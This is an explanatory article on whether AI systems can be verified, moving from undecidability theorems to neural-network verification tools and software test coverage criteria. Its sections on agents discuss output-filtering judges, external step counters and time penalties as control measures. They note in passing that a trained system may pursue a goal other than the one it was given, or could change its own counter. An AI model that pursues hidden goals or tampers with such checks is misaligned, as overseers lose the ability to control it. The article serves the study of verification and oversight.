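AI systems are programs, so some researchers in AI alignment, the study of whether AI systems do what their designers intend, have applied these theorems to them. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued from the halting problem that no algorithm can determine in general whether an AI system would harm people. Fox (2024) partly disagreed in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He accepted that it can be logically impossible to ensure that machines meet certain human wishes, but concluded that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, so such questions are not automatically undecidable.

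Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary systems and look for a class for which it is decidable. They assume that a *judge* already exists, a program that takes an input and the system's output and returns true if the output is acceptable. The system is aligned if the judge returns true for every input. No verifier can determine this for every system, because a system could contain a copy of the verifier, run it on itself and then do the opposite of what the verifier predicted, as `contrary` does.

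Many neural networks always halt. A simple feed-forward network performs a fixed number of basic operations and then stops. If its input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a tester can run the network and the judge on each one. Melo and colleagues describe alignment in this case as "decidable, though intractable". With 20 input bits, the test takes about a million runs. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, L is 784 and the test takes about 10^236 runs.

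This is the same argument from finite inputs, and its premises hold for such a network because the inputs can be listed, every run ends, and the judge exists by assumption. That last assumption is a large one, because writing down what counts as acceptable behaviour is among the hardest parts of alignment. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and add that decidability is a starting point for alignment rather than a solution.

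They also propose a way to avoid the test. The judge checks each output while the system is in use, and if it returns false, the system gives a fixed substitute that the judge accepts. This works for any network that always finishes, however many inputs there are, but only if every input has an acceptable substitute. A chatbot can usually decline to answer, but a car approaching a pedestrian at speed may have no safe option left, in which case filtering its outputs cannot help.

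Melo and colleagues point out that the guarantee can fail when the network runs inside a loop. A language model generates text one piece at a time and normally stops when it produces a special end marker. Nothing ensures that it will produce the marker, so developers also set a maximum length. An *agent* is a program that calls the model repeatedly, acts on its answers and feeds the results back in. The series of calls may never end, even if each call does. The judge also assesses only one answer at a time, and a series of acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable course of action.

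A counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of calls restores decidability but does little to reduce the computation that exhaustive testing needs. Suppose each call brings in 20 new bits from outside, which can take any value. One call then has about a million possible inputs, and ten calls have 2^200, or about 10^60, possible input sequences. If the agent can also write notes to a disk or a website and read them back later, those notes are stored state, and the tester has to include them.

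Melo and colleagues suggest a second way to make an agent stop: its goal could include a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any possible reward. This is weaker than a counter outside the agent, which works whatever goal the agent pursues, provided that the agent cannot change the counter. The penalty ends the run only if the agent pursues the goal it was given, and the paper is motivated by the worry that a trained system may pursue a different one.

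Melo and colleagues also argue that checking a finite computer takes a much larger computer, which needs a still larger one to check it, and so on without end. This overstates the memory needed. To find out whether a machine with M bits ever stops, a checker needs only enough memory to simulate the machine and count up to 2^M steps, which is little more than 2M bits. The obstacle is time, as Melo and colleagues recognise elsewhere when they recommend designing systems with limits nearer to 2^80 steps than 2^1,000,000. Even 2^80 steps would take a billion processors two weeks at a billion steps a second each.

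### The reply from Trakhtenbrot's theorem

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that finiteness does not make verification possible. He relies on a theorem that the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns *finite structures*, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them, such as 20 towns and a list of the direct roads between them. A sentence of first-order logic can describe such a structure using "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not", such as "every town has a road leading out of it". A computer can check this sentence on one map by going through the towns. But Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether it holds on all finite maps, however large.

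His theorem, too, follows from the halting problem. For any program A, one can write a sentence that describes the complete record of a finished run of A. The objects are the time steps and memory cells, and the relations state what each cell contains at each step. If A stops, its record is a finite structure that fits the sentence, and otherwise no finite structure fits. The negation of the sentence therefore holds in every finite structure exactly when A never stops. A computer could search all structures with one object, then all with two, and so on. It would eventually find a structure that violates the negation if one exists, but otherwise the search would never end.

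Gumbau Mezquita uses the structures to represent hardware configurations and the sentence to represent a safety requirement. He grants that "Certifying safety for any specific, fixed finite structure is decidable", but adds that it can be intractable. He objects that a guarantee for an artificial general intelligence has to cover whichever configuration the system turns itself into next. He says Melo and colleagues have only moved the difficulty from the single system to the collection of all finite systems.

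This objection does not apply to a system that never changes. The owner of one Zune does not need to know whether the date routine would work on every finite device. Strictly speaking, the objection also does not apply to a system that changes but can never exceed a known number of bits, because it has only finitely many possible configurations and a tester could in principle check them all. Trakhtenbrot's theorem requires a collection with no upper limit on size. Physical machines always have some limit, but it is so high that relying on it would be as useless in practice as counting 2^M states.

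Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out only a general method, so a particular sentence may still have a proof. The short proof that the corrected Zune loop must end holds for every starting number and every integer width, so it covers infinitely many finite configurations. Developers who want a system to remain safe as it grows can try to design it so that such a proof exists. Melo and colleagues similarly recommend building systems from parts with proven properties.

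Gumbau Mezquita also studies systems that rewrite themselves, treating self-modification as a computable rule that takes one program and returns the next. He proves that if a rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the rule preserves that program's status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status.

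He infers from this that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe, even if the present one is known to be. The inference fails for some of the rules he allows, including the one in his own example. In that example, a program is "safe" if it returns an answer on every input, and the rule produces a program that can return an answer only on input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right.

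The inference does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it returns 0 on input 0, and each update makes it treat input 0 as it previously treated input 1. The updated version is safe only if the present version returns 0 on input 1, which is undecidable in general, even when the present version is known to be safe. His conclusion is therefore right about some self-modifying systems, but not all.

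Even for the rules where it holds, the result assumes that runs have no time limit. If the inputs are few and each run has a deadline, a tester can apply the rule, keep the new version out of service, and try every input on it before putting it into use. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a similar scheme, in which the system halts after every change until a verifier has approved it. He notes that halting reduces availability, and that a system that does not wait will act for a time without a valid certificate. Repeated tests cannot give the tester a single certificate, issued today, for all later versions.

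Neither paper reports an experiment. Melo and colleagues write that they restate established theorems and make no empirical contribution. Gumbau Mezquita offers proofs, and he calls it an empirical question whether any particular system's changes will make it unsafe. In practice, their disagreement depends on how often the system changes and how long a full test takes. A tester could rerun the Zune's date routine on every input after each software update in less than a second. An agent that rewrote itself after every answer would need a new test each time, and with 2^200 input sequences to try, the test before its second answer would never finish.

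## Whether inspecting a system can replace running every input

No tester could run an agent on 2^200 input sequences, but one who has the code, or the weights (the numbers that determine what a neural network computes), can try reading them. For example, reading the Zune's date routine is enough to find its fault without running it. On some systems, inspection can replace more runs than any computer could carry out, but nobody knows whether some method of inspection could save that much work on every system.

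### The search for one bad input

Computer scientists usually study this question with *Boolean circuits*. A circuit takes n bits, passes them through AND, OR and NOT gates, and outputs a single bit. It has no loops, so every run ends. If a component has a fixed input size and a fixed number of steps, an engineer can rewrite it as a circuit. For the Zune, the day count needs 15 bits, and the circuit contains 50 copies of the loop's body, one for each turn a correct run might need. The circuit also includes gates for the oracle, and it outputs 1 if the day is in range and the routine's answer is wrong or missing, and 0 otherwise.

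The date routine is correct for every day if and only if no input makes this circuit output 1. Deciding whether any input does so is called *circuit satisfiability*, or Circuit-SAT. It belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that anyone can check quickly. Here the evidence is a failing input. If the routine fails on day 366, for example, a tester given that day can confirm the failure with one run. Nobody knows of equally short evidence that works for every "no".

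Circuit-SAT is also *NP-complete*, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. This is because an engineer can write any quick check of evidence as a circuit that takes the evidence as input, and evidence exists exactly when some input makes that circuit output 1. "Fast" here means *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

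Even if they are right, inspection could still be much faster than enumeration. At a billion steps a second, a method that took 2^(n/2) steps would check a 64-bit domain in about 4 seconds, while enumeration would take 585 years. The *exponential time hypothesis* conjectures that the worst-case time for satisfiability grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero, which would still allow a method that takes 2^(n/2) steps. A stronger version, the *strong exponential time hypothesis*, implies that no method can guarantee finishing within 1.99^n steps for circuits of moderate size.

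*Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) notes that a tester who can only run a system with n-bit inputs needs time proportional to 2^n in the worst case, or 2^(n/2) with a quantum computer. A system that fails on a single input behaves like a correct one on all the others, so a tester who picks inputs at random has to try half of them for an even chance of finding the failure. No one has proved a comparable limit for a tester who can inspect the circuit.

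### Finite versions of Rice's theorem

Enumeration can decide any semantic property of a circuit, so a finite version of Rice's theorem can establish only that the decision is hard, not that it is impossible. Replacing "undecidable" with "hard" in the original theorem doesn't work. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) repeats a counterexample from Borchert and Stephan. Some circuits output 0 when every input bit is 0 and others don't, but a single run on that input shows whether a given circuit does.

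Borchert and Stephan avoided such cases by considering only *counting properties*, which depend on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. Examples are "no input gives 1" and "an odd number of inputs give 1". They proved that every counting property, except those that all or no circuits have, is at least as hard to decide as every problem in UP. UP contains the NP problems for which each "yes" answer has exactly one valid proof. It may be easier than NP, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for all its problems.

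Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, extended the result to problems with at most k pieces of evidence, for any fixed k. Extending it to a larger class called SPP, for every counting property, would mean that a polynomial-time algorithm with access to an NP solver could solve everything in SPP, which they consider unlikely. They did extend it to SPP for counting properties where a fast procedure can keep finding larger counts that qualify and larger counts that don't, such as "an odd number".

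Barak and colleagues formulated a conjecture, the "scaled-down Rice's theorem", that having the circuit gives no great advantage over running it. If a fast algorithm can decide a semantic property from the circuit, then a fast randomised algorithm can also decide it by running the circuit on inputs of its choice, knowing only the circuit's size. The property that can be decided with one run fits this conjecture. Satisfiability fits only if no fast algorithm can decide it from the circuit, because deciding it from runs alone takes about 2^n of them. A proof of the conjecture would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

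Barak and colleagues refuted a stronger version, in which the algorithm has to be right only for circuits from a specified collection. Two programs illustrate the idea. The first returns a secret number when it receives a secret password, and 0 for anything else. The second takes a program, runs it on the password, and returns 1 if the secret number comes out. Anyone who has the first program's code can give it to the second and get a 1. Someone who can only run the two programs would have to guess the password to distinguish the first from a program that always returns 0.

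To make this work for a single circuit, Barak and colleagues combined the parts and used encryption. In the resulting collection of circuits, a fast algorithm can work out a circuit's secret bit by reading any circuit that computes the same function, but a fast algorithm that can only run the circuit can't do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Inspection can therefore be far more effective than testing, at least for circuits designed to show this.

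The original conjecture was still open when Impagliazzo and colleagues studied it under the name "Black-Box Hypothesis". They showed that refuting it in certain natural ways would also give a surprisingly good method for Circuit-SAT. Suppose an inspector could quickly tell from a circuit whether an odd number of inputs make it output 1. Given a circuit that outputs 1 for failures, a solver could add random conditions on the input until, with reasonable probability, exactly one failing input remained. Because one is odd and zero is even, the inspector's answer would then reveal the failure. Repeating this with new conditions would make missing a failure very unlikely.

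Impagliazzo and colleagues extended this argument, which builds on work by Valiant and Vazirani, to other properties that are easy to decide from the circuit. The extended argument applies to such a property if, for some function with a small circuit, changing the output on any one of exponentially many inputs would change whether the function has the property. Circuit-SAT could then be solved by circuits small enough to contradict a version of the exponential time hypothesis. They conjecture that the Black-Box Hypothesis is false exactly when Circuit-SAT has a reasonably efficient algorithm.

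Like Rice's theorem, these results apply only to general methods, and the circuits that engineers build may be much easier to inspect than the hardest ones.

### How solvers rule out many inputs at once

A *SAT solver* searches for an input that makes a circuit output 1, which here means a failure. It fixes the value of one bit, works out which other values this forces, and continues until it finds a failing input or a contradiction, rather than trying complete inputs one after another. Suppose the input has 64 bits and the solver finds that no failure is possible when bit 3 is 1 and bit 7 is 0. It records this as a rule, which excludes 2^62 inputs, a quarter of the domain. If the rules eventually exclude every input, the system never fails. On some circuits, each rule may exclude very few inputs, and the search can then take as long as running every input, or longer.

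A *model checker* examines the states that a system can reach. For example, a tester may want to know whether the door lock that shuts down after three wrong codes can ever open afterward. The tester can't try every sequence of codes, because a sequence can have any length. But if the lock's program treats all 9,999 wrong codes alike, a model checker can handle them as one kind of attempt. Combining the four possible counts of wrong codes (zero to three) with the two kinds of attempt (right or wrong) gives eight cases, which cover every sequence.

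Solvers for neural networks group inputs too, usually by calculating ranges. Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and then apply the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Consider a tiny network whose two inputs, a and b, lie between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose that y must never exceed 1.5. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the requirement, so the solver splits the problem into two cases. The second term is 0 if a is at least b, and the first term is 0 if a is less than b, so y is at most 1 in both cases. Together, the two cases cover more than a billion billion pairs of 32-bit floats.

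Researchers call the calculation of ranges *bound propagation* and the splitting *branch and bound*. Each ReLU has two cases, so splitting a network with 300 of them can produce up to 2^300 cases. The method is practical only when the bounds settle most cases after a few splits.

### Network verification from ACAS Xu to 2026

An experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, used neural networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network took five numbers describing the relative position, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scored five possible pieces of advice, such as a turn to the left. Five 32-bit numbers have 2^160 possible combinations, far too many to enumerate. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of these networks with a new solver called Reluplex. One property was that a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another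 aircraft was straight ahead, approaching and within a certain distance. Reluplex kept the number of cases manageable by splitting a ReLU into its two linear cases only when necessary.

The networks were small by today's standards, but they are still a benchmark in an annual competition for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, won in both years. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, adds the rule-recording method of SAT solvers.

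The benchmarks now include much larger networks that classify images, but typical questions about them are narrow. For example, a tool may have to prove that small changes to one picture can't change the network's answer. If the picture has 784 pixels with 256 shades of grey, and each pixel may become one shade lighter or darker, the proof covers about 10^374 pictures, far more than anyone could test. But it doesn't cover the rest of the roughly 10^1888 possible pictures of that size.

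The tools in the competition can also make mistakes, so a correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a failure has to produce a failing input. The organisers can check that input with a single run, but they have no similarly quick way to check a claim that no failing input exists.

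Rounding makes even the single run less decisive. Many tools treat the network's calculations as exact, but the network runs on floating-point numbers, which are rounded. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the requirements, and Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. Since 2026 a failing input has had to satisfy the stated conditions exactly. If its output breaks the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool that claims a proof. The organisers also fixed the version of the software that runs the network, because borderline results can change with the order of the calculations. An exhaustive test on the finished product avoids this problem because it checks the rounded answers users will get.

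### Networks with fewer bits

Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete too. According to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026), the Reluplex work claimed this, and Sälzer and Lange showed it in 2021. The proof builds logical gates out of ReLUs. For a bit x, ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT. If s is the sum of three bits, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) computes OR, since it is 1 when at least one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. For n bits with sum s, ReLU(s − (n − 1)) computes AND. A network can therefore imitate any logical formula, so a fast verifier for networks would also solve satisfiability quickly.

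Developers often *quantise* networks, storing and processing their numbers with fewer bits. Alsmann and colleagues prove that verification stays NP-complete even though quantising reduces the number of possible inputs. This is because the gates need only the numbers 0, ½ and 1, and enough bits to hold the sums.

In 2021 Henzinger and colleagues showed that a form of the problem is at least as hard as anything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers generally believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, so some readers concluded that quantisation makes verification harder. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the added difficulty to the requirements, which in that form can refer to individual bits. Their own results show that the number format matters as well. If the network is already quantised, the problem is NP-complete even with bit-level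 requirements. It reaches PSPACE when the number of bits is also part of the question. A seven-digit number can specify inputs a million bits wide, so a single failing input can be exponentially longer than the question.

These classes describe how the work can grow as networks and formats get larger, but small cases can still be easy. A quantised network with four 4-bit inputs has 65,536 possible input combinations, so a tester can try them all.

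Inspection can also cover faults in memory. Flipping one stored bit can change an 8-bit weight from 85 to −43. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks whether any such flip could make a network break a requirement within a given range of inputs. The tool lets a weight vary over ranges that contain its possible flipped values. In tests on networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden units, this was up to 30 times faster than analysing a separate network for each flip. When the ranges are too loose to give an answer, the tool uses a slower exact solver.

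### Proofs based on what a network has learned

Most verification tools use only a network's general architecture and its weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding the method a network has learned can shorten a proof about it. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. This task has 64^4, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, so they could also run every one and compare the results.

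Each network learned to give the four numbers weights that grow by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, and then to copy the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues used these findings to design proofs that need far fewer calculations than running every sequence.

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 networks |
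|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.92% (exact) |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without correcting for shared numbers | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second method relies on a mathematical property of these transformers. For the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, the network combines the contributions of the four numbers in a weighted average, so 10 and 20 together can't cause a larger error than the worse of the two would if it filled both positions. If the network is right on simpler sequences such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30, it must also be right on the original. The proof therefore has to consider only the largest number, the last number and one other, along with how often the other occurs. It assumes the numbers are in the worst possible order.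 This takes about 4 million times fewer operations than running every sequence.

The guarantee is lower because any sequence not proven right counts as wrong. On average, the proof leaves about 790,000 sequences unproven, though the networks fail on only about 13,000. In principle, a tester could then learn the exact accuracy by running only the unproven sequences, about a twentieth of the total.

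The proofs that need less computation bound parts of the calculation separately and add the worst cases, instead of going through combinations of three numbers. The result can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes 10 when the largest number is 40 and 0 when it is 41, while another contributes 0 and 10 in those cases. Their sum is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues correct for this by moving the average contribution for each shared number from one part to the other before taking the minimums. This raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 percent.

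For this task, running every sequence is still the better way to find the accuracy, if that is all someone wants to know. A processor that performs a trillion operations a second would finish in less than two and a half minutes. Gross and colleagues used sequences of four numbers because that was the longest length at which they could feasibly run them all. Sequences of ten numbers would have more than a billion billion possibilities, while the work for the second method grows only with the square of the length. A shorter proof would then be the only option, though it might guarantee less than it does for four numbers.

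The main obstacle is that any simplified description of a network leaves small errors, and a proof has to cover the worst way they could combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's matrices separately, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

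Later work has made limited progress. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. Their proof method ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful guarantee, which suggests they left out something important.

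Researchers had to write all these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the process with a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers of the original network as a combination of simpler features. At each layer, the proof multiplies the description's earlier error by a constant and adds the new error from that layer. If the constant were 3, an error in the first layer could grow almost 20,000-fold by the tenth.

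Part of the new error arises because several features can affect the same unit at once. In experiments on a 33-million-parameter language model, adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30 to 80 percent, but made the description of the model's activity about 20 percent less accurate. The method gives useful bounds for some single layers but none for a full model, and the paper calls it "not yet practically applicable to large models".

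## Coverage criteria and the standards that require them

When a system has too many inputs to test and no useful proof is available, testers have to choose some inputs and decide when they have tested enough. A *coverage criterion* is a rule for making that decision, and it specifies which parts of the code, or which combinations of inputs, the tests must exercise. Safety standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment rely on several such criteria. Each criterion depends on an assumption about the untested inputs, and the tests can miss a fault if that assumption is wrong.

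### When a few tests prove as much as all of them

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart asked when a selected set of tests can show that a program has no errors. They remarked, in a passage quoted in *A contribution to the theory of program testing*, that people knew less about the theory of testing than about the theory of proving programs correct, even though they tested often and seldom wrote proofs.

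Their answer depends on two properties, which the survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) defines. A criterion is *reliable* for a program if the program either passes every test set that satisfies the criterion or fails every one. It is *valid* if, whenever the program has an error, at least one of those test sets reveals it.

If a criterion is both valid and reliable, a program that passes any one of its test sets is correct. If the program had an error, at least one test set would reveal it because the criterion is valid, and then every test set would because the criterion is reliable, so the program could not have passed any of them.

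The Zune's date routine, which freezes on the last day of every leap year, shows how the properties can come apart.

| The tester runs the routine on | Reliable? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one day in January | Yes, every such test passes | No, none of them reveals the fault |
| Any one day from 1980 to 1983 | No, 1 of the 1,461 days fails | Yes, day 366 reveals the fault |
| The last day of any one leap year | Yes, every such test fails | Yes |

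Only the last criterion is sure to expose this fault. A tester is unlikely to choose it without already suspecting a problem with leap years, and it could miss a fault that affects other days.

Weyuker and Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that every criterion has at least one of the two properties for any given program. If its test sets give different results, the program has failed at least one of them, which reveals an error. If none of them reveals an error, they all give the same result. A tester who knows only that a criterion is reliable has therefore learned very little, since the January tests are reliable too.

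Running every input on a finite list has both properties, but Howden's result means that no computable criterion has both for every program. Researchers therefore turned to criteria that testers could use in practice. Testers can use a criterion to decide when to stop or to measure how much of the program they have tested, such as 85 percent of the branches. Zhu and colleagues wrote that it remained unclear exactly how such a measurement relates to the program's correctness.

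### Equivalence classes and boundary values

The simplest way to choose tests is to divide the domain into *equivalence classes*, groups of inputs that the program should treat alike, and test at least one member of each. For the Zune, days in leap years could form one class and days in ordinary years another. Testing day 100 (in 1980) and day 500 (in 1981) would cover both classes, but the faulty routine passes both tests.

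Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a class, so testers add *boundary values*. Four tests, on the first and last days of 1980 and 1981 (days 1, 366, 367 and 731), would have caught the fault that stopped a million players, because day 366 freezes the routine. The number of tests grows with the number of classes and edges, not with the number of inputs in each class.

In *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, Gaudel and Le Gall (2008) treat every selection of tests as an assumption about the program. Their example is a container of numbers. One rule for it is that adding a number and then removing it gives back the original container. Testing this rule exhaustively would take infinitely many tests, one for each combination of number and container. A tester who tries one number in place of all the others relies on a *uniformity hypothesis*, the assumption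 that if the program is right for one member of a class, it is right for all of them.

This hypothesis fails if the program distinguishes inputs that the tester has grouped together. Suppose a programmer replaces the Zune's loop with a table that lists the first day of each year, and mistypes the entry for 2017. The routine gives wrong answers throughout 2017, so an exhaustive test would fail 365 times. The tests on 1980 and 1981 still pass, because the tester let 1981 stand for all 38 ordinary years in the domain.

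### Statements, branches and paths

Testers who can see the code can choose inputs according to what the code does with them. *Statement coverage* requires the tests to run every statement at least once. *Branch coverage* requires them to take every possible branch of each decision at least once. Testers never need more tests than there are statements or branches, and they usually need far fewer because each test runs many of them. Testers who rely on these criteria assume that a faulty piece of code will give a wrong result when it runs.

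Testing day 732 alone ran every statement of the Zune's loop and gave the right date, while branch coverage would have forced the tester to include a day on which the Zune froze. But branch coverage can't reveal code that the programmer forgot to write. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 2100 will be an ordinary year. A repaired date routine might treat every fourth year as a leap year, even though it has to work for every 16-bit day count, up to the year 2159. Tests on a few days from the 1980s can exercise every branch, and they all pass. Because the code has no branch for the exception, branch coverage doesn't require a test of 2100. An exhaustive test fails first on 1 January 2101, which the routine reports as day 366 of 2100.

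*Path coverage* is stricter and requires the tests to follow every route from the start of the program to the end. A program with ten yes-or-no decisions in a row has up to 1,024 routes, and a loop with no limit on its repetitions can create infinitely many. Tests that cover every path can still miss errors. For example, a program that squares a number when it should double it has only one path, and testing it with 0 or 2 covers that path without revealing the error. Goodenough and Gerhart used examples to show why covering all statements, predicates or paths does not usually make a test reliable.

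Testers can also plant faults in a program to measure how well a set of tests finds them. They make many copies of the program, each with a small change such as ">" in place of "≥", and count how many copies the tests expose. Zhu and colleagues call the result the *mutation score*. It is informative if tests that expose planted faults also expose real ones. If someone had planted the Zune's fault in a correct date routine, the tester could have exposed it only by trying the last day of a leap year. But a person who doesn't think of the year 2100 won't plant a fault in how the program handles it.

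### Modified condition/decision coverage

Safety software often acts on decisions that combine several conditions. A *condition* is a part that is true or false, such as "the wheels are on the ground", and a *decision* is the whole expression. Testing every combination of n independent conditions takes 2^n tests. John Chilenski and Steven Miller developed *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) to give nearly as much confidence with far fewer tests.

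The tests must make every condition, and the decision as a whole, come out both true and false. They must also show that each condition can independently affect the outcome, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*. In the basic form of the rule, showing this for a condition takes a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. One test can belong to several pairs, so n conditions need at least n + 1 tests.

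Four of the eight input combinations for the decision "(A or B) and C" are enough to satisfy MC/DC. A faulty program that uses "exclusive or" in place of "or" passes all four, where "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of A and B is true.

| A, B, C | (A or B) and C | (A exclusive-or B) and C | In the MC/DC set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T F T | T | T | Yes |
| F F T | F | F | Yes |
| F T T | T | T | Yes |
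| T F F | F | F | Yes |
| T T T | T | **F** | No |
| T T F | F | F | No |
| F T F | F | F | No |
| F F F | F | F | No |

TFT and FFT differ only in A, FTT and FFT only in B, and TFT and TFF only in C. The two inputs in each pair produce different outcomes. They also do so in the faulty program, so a tool that measures coverage on the actual code would report 100 percent. The program fails only on TTT, which the criterion doesn't require.

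Many other mistakes could go undetected in the same way. There are 2^8 = 256 possible logical functions of three conditions. Four tests fix four of the eight outcomes, which leaves 2^4 = 16 functions that pass, and 15 of them are wrong. MC/DC assumes that programmers are unlikely to write any of those 15, but confusing two kinds of "or" is a natural mistake. Running all eight tests would catch every wrong function.

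For a decision with ten conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests, and the full set of combinations has 1,024. With 20 conditions, the numbers are 21 and about a million. A computer can run a million simple tests in a second, so machine time is seldom a good reason to leave combinations out. Finding inputs that produce each combination and working out the expected answers takes more effort. Some combinations may also be impossible. If A means "the altitude is below 1,000 feet" and B means "the altitude is above 2,000 feet", A and B can't both be true.

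MC/DC counts each appearance of a condition separately, so "(A and B) or (A and C)" has three inputs but four conditions. Because no test can change one A without changing the other, testers need a looser form of the criterion for such expressions. MC/DC also applies wherever the code calculates a true-or-false value, even if it only stores the value for later use.

### Combinations of settings

Many products have settings that users can combine freely. Ten yes/no settings have 1,024 combinations. *Combinatorial testing* covers every combination of any t settings, where t is a small number. With t = 2, testers call it pairwise testing. The ten settings form 45 pairs with four combinations each, and six tests cover all 180 of them:

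| Test | Settings switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each setting is on in exactly three of tests 2 to 6, and no two settings have the same three. Since there are only five of these tests, any two settings are on together at least once. Each is also on at least once while the other is off, because their sets of three tests differ. Both are off in test 1.

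Ten tests can cover every combination of options for any two settings among as many as 126 two-option settings, which have about 10^38 combinations in all. Settings with more options need more tests. If one setting has three options and another has four, those two alone need 12 tests.

Pairwise testing is only sufficient if no failure depends on three or more settings at once. The six tests above miss a fault that causes a failure only when A, F and J are all on. Any other six tests would also miss some combinations of three settings. Ten settings have 120 groups of three, each with eight combinations, for a total of 960. Each test covers only 120 of these combinations, so six tests miss at least 240. Thirteen tests are enough to cover all 960.

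How large t should be depends on how many conditions real failures involve. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Richard Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo used reports of failures in four kinds of software to count how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure.

| Software | One condition | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Up to six |
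|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser (Mozilla) | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Web server (Apache) | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA scientific database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Pairwise tests could have triggered 97 percent of the medical device failures, but only 70 percent of those in the web server. None of the failures needed more than six conditions. In later data on network security software, 65 percent of failures needed at most two conditions, 90 percent at most three, and all at most five.

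These figures support testing with t between 4 and 6, but they don't show that such tests would find every fault. They come from failures that people noticed and reported in enough detail to analyse. A failure that requires eight conditions rarely occurs in normal use, so it is less likely to be among them. The tests must also include the right values. The Zune froze when two conditions held, a leap year and 366 remaining days, but pairwise tests would have missed this if the tester had included only days 1, 100 and 365.

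### Every input up to a chosen size

Bounded-exhaustive tests try every list, tree or diagram up to a size limit. They rely on the *small-scope hypothesis* that most faults cause a failure on at least one small input. Gaudel and Le Gall's *regularity hypothesis* is the stronger assumption that a program is correct for every size if it is correct up to the limit.

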